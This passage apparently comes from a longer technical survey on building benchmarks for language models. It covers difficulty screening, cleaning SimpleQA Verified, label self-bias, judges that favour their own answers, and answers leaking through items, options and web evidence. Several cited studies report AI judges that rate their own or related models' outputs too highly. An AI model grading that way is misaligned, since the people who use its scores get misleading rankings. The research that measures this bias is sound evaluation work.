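The researchers ran 21 judges and rated judges and items on one scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank players from the results of their matches. If a judge has strength s and an item has difficulty h, the chance that the judge gets the item right is

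s / (s + h).

An item that even strong judges fail receives a very high difficulty rating. A human audit of 120 items found that label noise was concentrated among the hardest ones. The researchers also trained a model on part of the data, and this separate experiment pointed to many of the same items. They therefore dropped the items with the highest ratings.

This rule must also remove some valid items that are very hard, and these are the most useful for comparing the best judges. The rule suits RankJudge because the pipeline can generate more items and the strongest judges still have room to improve on the items that remain.

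### SimpleQA Verified, stage by stage

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers cleaned OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions about obscure facts that models must answer from memory. They wanted to remove repetition and errors without making the benchmark easier. They screened the questions for difficulty several times during the cleaning and reported how one model's score changed.

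The screening models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the F1 score of a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this benchmark, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
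|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions by embedding | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove similar questions by shared words | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
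| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Final difficulty screen | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three filtering steps reduced repetition. SimpleQA contained, for example, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers first allowed only one question per source page, then removed questions whose cosine similarity to another question was above 0.77, and then reviewed by hand those that shared many words. When they could keep only one of several questions, they preferred one that all three screening models had failed.

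The researchers next removed all 809 questions that cited websites whose owners tell AI developers' crawlers not to use their pages. A third of SimpleQA's questions asked for a date, so the researchers then balanced the set, again keeping the hardest questions in each group.

By this stage, the researchers had favoured hard questions in four of the five cuts before checking whether the labels were right, an order that lets wrong labels accumulate. In the next step, reconciliation, models with web search looked for answers, and the researchers compared these with the original sources. They corrected some labels and removed questions that were ambiguous or whose sources disagreed. They also removed questions with numerical answers if the sources did not support the label to within 5%.

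Reconciliation removed 145 questions, or 12% of the set at that point. The scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered only about 35% of them correctly, compared with 54% of the whole set. As in Humanity's Last Exam, the doubtful questions had looked harder than the rest.

The researchers also found that some numeric labels were too strict. One question asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The label was 8,282, so the grader had marked 8,333 as wrong. The new label accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost two points without removing any questions.

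Cleaning had made the benchmark easier, so the researchers applied the screen again and dropped 73 questions that all three screening models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered nearly all of these correctly, so its score fell by 2.8 points, to within half a point of its score on the original SimpleQA. Someone comparing only those two scores might think that little had changed, although the researchers had removed more than three-quarters of the questions.

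This final screen could have raised the share of wrong labels only slightly. It removed 7% of the questions, so even if it kept every remaining wrong label, a 3% error rate would rise to 3.2%. It is less certain how many wrong labels remained. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the finished set, which suggests that few labels are wrong. But models with search tools also helped decide which labels to keep, so some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes. An independent human check of a random sample would give a better estimate.

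### The screen penalises its own models

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 70% of 2,000 correctly labelled questions, and the builder keeps the 600 that A fails. C, which comes from the same developer as A, fails 450 of the 600, while B, which is unrelated, fails 300. On the kept set, B scores 50%, C scores 25% and A scores zero, although all three were equally accurate on the full pool. The filtering puts A at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of self-bias, the advantage that a model can gain on a dataset it helped to build.

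In practice A scores slightly above zero, because a model's answers vary from run to run. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark. Its builders warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A newer model's large gain over one of these models is also hard to interpret, because the screening lowered the older model's score.

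The results for SimpleQA Verified partly fit this explanation. Of the 13 models tested, only three had significantly lower scores than on the original SimpleQA. GPT-4o, one of the screening models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to the screening model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4. GPT-5 and o3 each gained almost two points, and o4-mini gained 2.9.

These shifts changed some rankings. Claude Opus 4 was 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on the original questions but five points behind on the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 behind.

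However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third screening model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The new set also has a different mix of topics and answer types, which could have affected some models more than others. Haas and colleagues give stage-by-stage scores only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same scores for GPT-4o and a Claude model would show how much of the loss came from the screen.

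A builder can reduce the penalty by screening with models from many developers, although this mostly spreads it across more models. It is simpler to name the screening models and report their scores, and those of closely related models, separately from the rest.

### Verifying every survivor

The main argument for difficulty screens is that they save expert time. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, checking all 2,340 companies would take about 507 hours, while checking only the 600 left after the screen would take 130. If the checker is equally good on both sets, the order of screening and checking doesn't affect the result, because a wrong label stays in the dataset only if it gets past both.

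This defence works only if someone then checks every surviving item. An audit sample of 100 estimates the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. The check must also be very good. To bring the share of wrong labels back down to its level before the screen, without rejecting any sound items, the checker has to catch a fraction

1 − (1 − a) / d

of the wrong labels that survive. With the earlier figures, that is 68% if the screening model is 70% accurate, 89% if it is 90% accurate and 98% if it is 98% accurate. In other words, the checker has to be roughly as reliable as the screening model. The five-minute limit for Humanity's Last Exam was very unlikely to achieve that.

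The checker should also work out the answer without seeing the label. A reviewer who reads a plausible solution first may accept it, and a search-assisted model may repeat the original labeller's mistake. Zhai and colleagues' sensible rule is to include an item only if there is positive evidence that it is sound, not just because no one found a fault.

Following that rule takes a lot of expert work and still leaves some questions unresolved. After two rounds of expert work, 28% of Humanity's Last Exam was still undecided, including most of the questions in physics, engineering and the humanities that had failed the first round. A builder can drop such questions, but they are probably harder than average, so the final set will be easier than the builder intended. It may be impossible to write a reliable answer key for a benchmark so hard that its questions are near the limit of what experts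 know.

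## When the curating model is also tested

Suppose the builder of the takeover dataset uses one model as the web labeller and later ranks the same model against others. Each wrong label is a mistake that model made, and the model gains a point whenever it repeats the mistake during the test. This is one source of self-bias, and it raises the model's score, whereas a difficulty screen lowers the scores of the models used for screening.

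When a model is tested on questions it labelled, how often it repeats its labelling mistakes probably depends on whether it had more information while labelling. A model that writes the answer key for a maths test has the same information when it takes the test, so many of its errors will recur. The takeover labeller has news reports that the tested model lacks, so fewer of its errors should recur, except where both answer "no" for lack of evidence.

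### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes/no items have wrong labels, and models A and B each give the true answer on 800 items. A's errors are independent of the labelling errors, so A is right on 80% of the 900 correctly labelled items and scores 720 points there. On the 100 mislabelled items, its 80 true answers score nothing, but its 20 wrong answers match the labels and add 20 points. A therefore scores 740 out of 1,000, or 74%.

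B gives the same wrong answer as the label on all 100 mislabelled items and gets a point for each. Its other 100 errors fall among the 900 correctly labelled items, where it earns 800 points. Its total is 900 points, or 90%. A perfect model would get the same score against these labels, even though B gives 200 wrong answers.

In general, a model's expected score on yes/no items is

a − e + 2s,

where a is its true accuracy, e is the share of labels that are wrong, and s is the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. Here s is 2% for A (0.2 × 0.1) and 10% for B.

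Most models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the overlap between two models' errors from their error rates and the correlation ρ between the errors. For a model with error rate m = 1 − a, their formula gives

s = me + ρ√(m(1 − m)e(1 − e)).

With the numbers above, the expected score is 74% plus 24ρ percentage points. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured average error correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those correlations applied here, a model from the labeller's family would score 87% and a model from another family 82%, although both are 80% accurate.

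Neither formula includes the number of items, so a larger dataset leaves the gap between A and B at 16 points. The margin of error on A's score falls from about nine points with 100 items to about one point with 10,000, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain, but the score still centres on 74%.

Accurate labels limit the damage. Only items with wrong labels can make a model's score differ from its true accuracy, so if 10% of labels are wrong, each model's expected score is within 10 points of its accuracy. Shared errors then can't reverse a true gap of more than 20 points, but the gaps between leading models are usually much smaller.

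*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows the effect on real multiple-choice questions by using one model's answers as the key and scoring the other models against them. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

### Labels, topics, wording and grading

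Self-bias can also arise when the labels are correct. A model that chooses the questions may favour topics on which it performs well, and one that writes or rewrites them may use wording that it tends to interpret correctly. If the answers are open-ended, a model that grades them may also give higher scores to answers in its own style.

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the first three routes. Seven models each wrote benchmarks, which the researchers compared with human-made ones. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on the human-made one. It averaged 0.103 in maths, so a model of average ability would look about 10% better than average on its own maths test.

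To separate the causes, the researchers changed one part of the benchmark at a time. For example, they had a model label human-written questions, or reword them while keeping the human labels.

| | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From the model's labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| From its choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From its wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

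The parts add up to more than the total because the researchers measured each one separately. Labels were by far the largest source of bias on both tasks. This suggests that a builder who has people write the questions but lets a model answer them would keep most of the bias.

The estimates for individual models are less reliable. Some of the seven had probably seen the human-made questions during training, which would hide their self-bias and exaggerate the others'. For the row on choice of questions, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the models under test.

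Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling raises measured accuracy on average. Let pᵢ(y) be the chance that model i gives answer y to a question. Compared with labels from a model drawn at random from a group of T models, self-labelling raises the group's average accuracy by

(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))².

The formula doesn't include the true answer. Its sum of squares can't be negative and is zero only if all the models answer alike. If one model says "yes" 90% of the time and another 30%, their average measured accuracy is 70% when each is scored against its own labels and 52% when the labeller is one of the two picked at random.

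Grading bias can arise when a model marks free text, but not when a program compares yes/no answers with labels. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 11 models that interpret images graded one another's conversations. Even after the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model was overall, every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the weakest model.

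A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore used human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to control for quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated their own answers too highly, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. Self-bias also seems to depend on the type of criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

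### One model writes the test and grades it

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model both builds a test and takes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written each text graded its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where 1 is best.

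| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test. Claude's was −0.55, GPT's −0.29 and Gemini's −0.26. When an independent translation metric graded the outputs, the figures shrank to −0.09, −0.24 and −0.12. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading, while most of GPT's came from the texts.

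Although the prompt asked for varied topics and styles, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Over a fifth of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. When the models instead wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, self-bias was at most 0.15 in size.

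The researchers also compared the models on open-ended chatbot prompts. In English and Korean, self-bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, nearly the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. The researchers describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is wrong for GPT-4.1, so writing a test in a major language doesn't reliably remove self-bias.

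The main remedy was to generate four times as many texts as needed and keep the most varied. With the independent metric as grader, self-bias went from −0.24 on a random selection to −0.20 for GPT, from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.05 to 0.05 for Claude. These gains are modest for four times as much generation.

A strong model can rank much weaker ones reliably. On the Bemba tests, all three judging models put Gemma3-27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with similar average ranks. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, but Gemini ranked Gemma no more favourably than GPT did. This fits the earlier limit on how far shared errors can distort a ranking, since the ranked models differed widely and none of them had written the test. A builder can reasonably use a leading model to make a test for small models, but shouldn't rely on that test to compare the leading model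 with its closest rivals.

Xu and colleagues had no human ranking of these particular translations, so they used the other two models' judgments as the standard. Those models have their own biases, and the measured self-bias may include some real differences in quality.

### When people review a model's labels

People who check a model's labels may be inclined to accept the answers they see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, which they could reject.

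GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increases came entirely from the change in labels.

When people labelled without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared four times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. Reviewing suggestions did not save time, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about their quality.

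The suggestions may have corrected some human mistakes. The task was subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so their labels are not a perfect standard. But the 0.79 can't show that the models were right, because it measures agreement with people who had already seen the models' answers. Experts checking a factual label against a source would probably be harder to sway, although the experiment did not test this.

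Agreement among reviewers is also weaker evidence of reliable labels when they have all seen the same model's suggestions. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when unaided, and 38% when the screen had already highlighted them.

In the example of models A and B, if reviewers catch half of the wrong labels and never reject a correct one, they approve 95% of the labels, although only 90% were right. After their corrections, 5% are still wrong, so B scores 85% and A scores 77%. The review halves B's lead to eight points. The remaining errors are also likely to be the most plausible ones, which other models may make too.

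### Remedies

The easiest change is to use a curator from another company. In some settings this lowers the correlation between the two models' errors, but it may barely reduce the number they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The overlap also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate labeller may help more than an unrelated one.

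Among the strongest models, using a judge from a different company may not make the errors any more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

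A panel of different models reduces each curator's influence, even though the members' votes are correlated. In SILENCER, models pool topic ideas, reword each other's questions and reconsider their labels after seeing one another's answers. The system then combines their benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks whose scores agree with the combined result. On average, these steps cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation between the generated benchmarks' scores and those on human-made benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83.

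Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the benchmarks. In maths, the changes to individual questions and labels lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, and pooling the results with equal weights then lowered it to 0.022. With equal weights, self-bias stayed at about 0.021 as the number of questions per subtask rose from 50 to 200, but it fell from 0.031 to 0.008 as the number of generators rose from three to seven.

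However, labels can be wrong even when self-bias is near zero. The share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Yuan and colleagues' measure compares each model with a group average, so an error that raises every score equally cancels out. A model that gives the true answer where the panel is wrong is still marked wrong. The weighting could even make this worse, because it favours benchmarks that agree with the majority.

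Another option is to leave curators and judges out of the ranking. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models grade nine models' work on scientific requests, and two of the judges were also being tested. GPT-5.6-sol scored its own work 0.83 points higher on a ten-point scale than its strictness and the other judges' scores would predict. That is about twice the gap between first and second place. It was the only judge to rank itself first. For Grok 4.5, the difference was only 0.11 points.

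Excluding GPT-5.6-sol from the ranking would not have been enough, because it also placed the related model GPT-5.6-luna second, while both other judges placed it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether this was favouritism or a real disagreement about quality. They suggest keeping contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. Excluding curators from the ranking would also often remove the models readers most want to compare, because builders tend to use the strongest ones available.

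It can also be hard for a dataset builder to tell which models are related, because developers rarely publish their training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, count two models as related if they are the same model, belong to one family, or if one learned from the other or its outputs. They trained small models on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the small models. Each judge tended to favour the small model trained on its answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

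Labels from people who have not seen any model's answer deal with the problem most directly. They can be better for ranking models even if they contain more errors. Suppose model C is 85% accurate and model B is 80% accurate. If human labels are wrong on 15% of yes/no items, independently of both models, C scores 74.5% and B scores 71%, which is the right order. Now suppose model-written labels are wrong on only 10% of items, but B makes all of the same errors, while C's errors are independent of them. B then scores 90% and C scores 78%, so the less accurate model ranks first.

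Human errors aren't always independent of models' errors, because both may rely on the same misleading article. Blind labelling also takes much longer than approving suggestions if each item needs research, and few people can answer the hardest questions. A builder who can't have the whole dataset labelled blind can still collect blind labels for a random sample and score every model on that sample against both the blind and the original labels. If the curator's lead shrinks on the blind labels, self-bias is a likely cause.

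## Answers that leak into questions and evidence during construction

A correct label is of little use if the tested model can find it without doing the task, as with the company description that already called the firm a subsidiary. The builder can leak the answer through an item's wording, the choice of questions, or the pages the tested model may search. Models can also pick up answers after release, from training data or the published dataset itself, but the builder has less control over that.

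### Clues in the item

Some clues to the answer are in fields that nobody thinks of as part of the question. Suppose the builder stores a description, a web address, a staff count and the date of the last change for each company. After a company is sold, its address may redirect to the buyer's site, its staff count may disappear because the buyer now reports it, and the last change may fall in the week of the deal. A builder can look for these clues by training a simple classifier to predict the label from one field at a time. A field that predicts the label well isn't always a leak, since buyers may prefer firms of a certain size, but someone should check the date of its contents.

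Models that write questions often include the answer in them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated forecasting questions to train models. One model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. Each question came with a short background, rules for settling it and an answer copied from the article. A second model rejected faulty questions and chose the best one from each article. Over 40% of the 157,260 chosen questions contained the exact text of the answer, although the first model was instructed to avoid this.

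In their leak filter, the second model reads the title, background and rules, and replaces any details that reveal the answer with generic wording. A program then discards any question that still contains the exact answer. The model handled about 90% of the cases by rewriting or rejecting questions, and the program removed the rest. The whole stage discarded only 6,760 questions, or 4%, so rewriting must have saved most of the leaking ones.

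A model with eight billion parameters became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but better after training on 30,000 questions that had been through the leak filter. Training on 10,000 questions with every filter applied gave even better results. The model probably learned from the unfiltered questions to look for the answer in the question itself, which doesn't work on clean questions.

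Chandak and colleagues did not measure how such leaks affect benchmark scores, but the leaks would raise them. If 40% of a test's questions gave away the answer, a model that always copied it and got 30% of the other questions right would score 58%. The real effect would be smaller, because a question can contain the answer without revealing it, for example by listing every candidate in an election.

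An exact text search also misses indirect clues. One of their questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The search would miss a background note that described the winner by a previous job. The question also reveals that someone will be confirmed by that date. This revealed little because parliament had already scheduled the vote, but a question about who will replace a company's chief executive by 3 May could reveal a departure that nobody expected.

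### Guessing from the options alone

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the correct one. A model that writes three wrong options for a physics question may make them shorter or vaguer than the correct answer, or give them units that can't be right. A model being tested can then choose correctly without solving the problem.

To check for this, a builder hides the question, shuffles the options and asks a model to pick the most likely answer. If there are k options, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/k. If a share g of the items gives the answer away and the model guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

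g + (1 − g)/k.

A score of 40% on four-option items would therefore mean that about 20% of them reveal the answer. On 600 such items, guessing would score above 29% only about 1% of the time, so even a modest excess over 25% is worth investigating.

A high score doesn't always mean that the options are badly written. If the hidden question was "Which of these statements about friction is true?", a model can legitimately use knowledge of physics to answer it from the options. The model may also have memorised the item during training. Someone therefore has to read the items that the model gets right. Dropping them all automatically would also remove about a quarter of the sound four-option items, because the model would get those right by chance.

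Yes/no questions have no answer options that could give the answer away, but a builder can still check them for leaks by showing a weak model only the question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, before the outcomes were known. They trained it on the earlier questions in each dataset and tested it on the later ones. On four-option questions that another team had generated from daily news, its accuracy reached 80%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers rebuilt that dataset with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still scored 55%. On yes/no questions that people had written for Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, it scored 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

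A model this weak can't do much real forecasting, so most of its success on the news questions probably came from how the generating model wrote or chose them.

### Questions that exist because of the outcome

Newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't, and this affects any dataset that a model generates from news. One question in the dataset that Paleka and colleagues examined asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. A sensible forecaster would put the probability near zero, but one who knows that the questions come from news reports would correctly answer "yes". The researchers estimate that more than 90% of the questions are this specific, though they call the estimate subjective.

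Adding altered versions of each question with the opposite answer balances the labels. But the questions remain oddly specific, so results on the dataset are still weak evidence of how well a model forecasts questions people would really ask.

Some questions are missing for the same reason. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, and a generator that works from later news will not produce a question about its third-quarter revenue. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the answer would have turned out to be zero. The takeover dataset has a similar weakness if the builder takes companies from today's business directory, because firms that closed during 2025 may no longer be listed. Using a copy of the directory from January 2025 would avoid this.

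A question can also leak its answer because the builder already knows the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a dataset built in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was "no". A model with access to the dataset's build date could infer this without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

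They recommend including a question only if the builder could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the evaluation. The takeover question meets this condition because it asks about a date that has already passed. "Will another firm acquire this company before 2030?" would fail, because in 2026 the only answer anyone could confirm is "yes".

Filters can introduce the same bias into a good set of questions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, collected events from the betting site Polymarket and removed those too predictable to be useful. For each event, they averaged −ln(p) over the days with enough trading, where p is the probability the market gave to the outcome that later occurred. They dropped events that averaged below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

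This rule depends on the outcome, so it causes the same problem as keeping only the yes/no questions that a model got wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated market puts the favourite at 97% throughout in each of 100 events. The rule drops the 97 events that the favourite wins and keeps the three that it loses, so betting against the favourite would always succeed on the events that remain. A second rule kept events with small price movements only if the price had moved towards the eventual outcome overall. The two rules together removed only 45 of 423 evaluation events, so the distortion is probably limited. Screening on the market's forecast alone would avoid this distortion.

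### Evidence that already gives the verdict

A fact-checking dataset pairs claims with verdicts from journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes. The tested model receives a claim and some evidence, often from a web search, and must reach its own verdict. The journalists have usually published their article by the time the dataset builder runs that search, so the top result may well be the article containing the verdict.

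Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, set a rule that evidence "must not contain information that only existed after the claim was verified". They call evidence that breaks this rule leaked. They reason that such evidence will not be available to a system checking new rumours. According to one false claim, half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Until fact-checkers looked into it, nobody had a reason to publish a page saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks.

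A study of 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a large dataset whose builders had collected evidence through Google, searched for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and found leaked evidence for 55.6% of the claims. Adding telltale phrases such as "fake news" to the search raised this to 69.7%. In a manual check, 97 of 100 flagged claims had leaked evidence, but so did 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These figures suggest that about 77% of the claims had a leak.

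To find out whether models used the leaks, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's verdict from the search results alone. They hid the claim, much as the options-only test hides the question. BERT's macro F1 score was 52.0%, and showing it the claim as well raised this only to 52.6%, so it was hardly checking claims at all. With the claim hidden, it scored 59.7% where the automatic search had found a leak and 22.1% where it had not. The two groups had different mixes of verdicts, but leaked evidence also helped when the researchers compared results on the same claims.

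Blocking fact-checking sites does not remove every leak, because other pages repeat the verdict. For the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group, the leak was a text on Pinterest that called the story fake news. In MultiFC, blocking the known addresses would have left leaks for at least 14% of the claims, those whose leaks were detected only by the phrases. Newspapers also report on fact-checks, and several organisations may check the same claim.

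Filtering search results by word as well as by site removes more leaks but also loses evidence. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, searched the web for evidence on 17,856 PolitiFact claims. They excluded a list of American fact-checking sites and any result that mentioned words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence. A later news report that an official had denied a claim would still get through if it avoided those words.

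A trained detector can recognise the style of a fact-check without a list of sites. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, trained one on 91,632 articles, divided about equally between fact-checks, credible news and unreliable sources. It classified 79.5% of articles correctly from their titles and 89.0% from their full text. Adding a credibility rating for the website raised these figures to 91.5% and 94.4%. When the researchers ran the detector on the web evidence in VERITE, a dataset of claims about images, it classified 35.3% of the titles as fact-checks. This figure is approximate because the detector had only titles and no website ratings.

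Another problem is that the detector classifies texts by type of article, whereas a leak depends on whether the text reveals the verdict on a particular claim. A newspaper story that repeats PolitiFact's conclusion could count as credible news and pass. The researchers give the opposite example, a Snopes headline about whether a NASA photo shows a "portal" on Mars. The headline alone doesn't reveal the answer.

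Even if a filter removed every leaked page, the remaining evidence on many claims would not support the label "false". Among the 100 claims for which the automatic search had found no leak, Glockner and colleagues found genuine evidence against only 15. They also studied how journalists had refuted 75 false claims. The journalists found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in 20 cases, and in 49 they had to establish where the claim came from, for example by tracing it to a satirical article. When the remaining evidence does not support the label, a dataset builder has to give the tested model a way to investigate the claim's origin or accept "not enough evidence" as the right answer.

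### What date filters let through

Forecasting tests often let the tested model search the web and rely on the search engine to hide anything newer than the cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They took 393 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known and set the cutoff to the day each question opened. They had a model write 10 to 20 search queries per question, ran these through Google's date filter, and fetched 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. DuckDuckGo's filter returned 34,454 pages for 389 of the questions.

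OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much post-cutoff information it contained. A score of 0 means the page had no such information, or none relevant to the question. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | What the later information gives away | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something on the topic, but no help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
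| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained some information from after the cutoff. On Google, the share was about 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 but 27% for cutoffs in 2025, probably because site owners had less time to change the pages. The share for the takeover dataset, which has a cutoff in January 2025, would probably be nearer 27%.

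El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- **Updated pages.** One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but now listed launches up to 2023. Pages like this can also mislead web labellers.
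- **Related articles.** For the same question, Google returned an article from 2016 whose own text was unchanged. A box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Missing events.** Another question asked in October 2021 whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. A CNN timeline of the conflict ran from 1951 to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that there had been none. The researchers never scored this kind of clue above 3.
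- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update also stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. This answered a question about whether another country would join before 2024. A pipeline that double-checks the date printed on each page would have accepted it.

Two annotators labelled 134 pages to check the model's scores. The model gave the same score as they did on 76% of pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and its F1 score for pages that reveal the answer was 0.82. The sample included at least 19 pages at each score, so leaks were probably much more common in it than in the full set, and it can't be used to estimate how often the model wrongly flags an ordinary page. One flagged page is enough to count a question as leaking, so with 99 pages per question, a false score of 4 on one page in 1,000 would flag 9% of questions even if no page leaked the answer. The figure of 41%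 may therefore be somewhat too high, although the model saw only selected passages of long pages and may have missed leaks in them.

### How much the leaks help a forecaster

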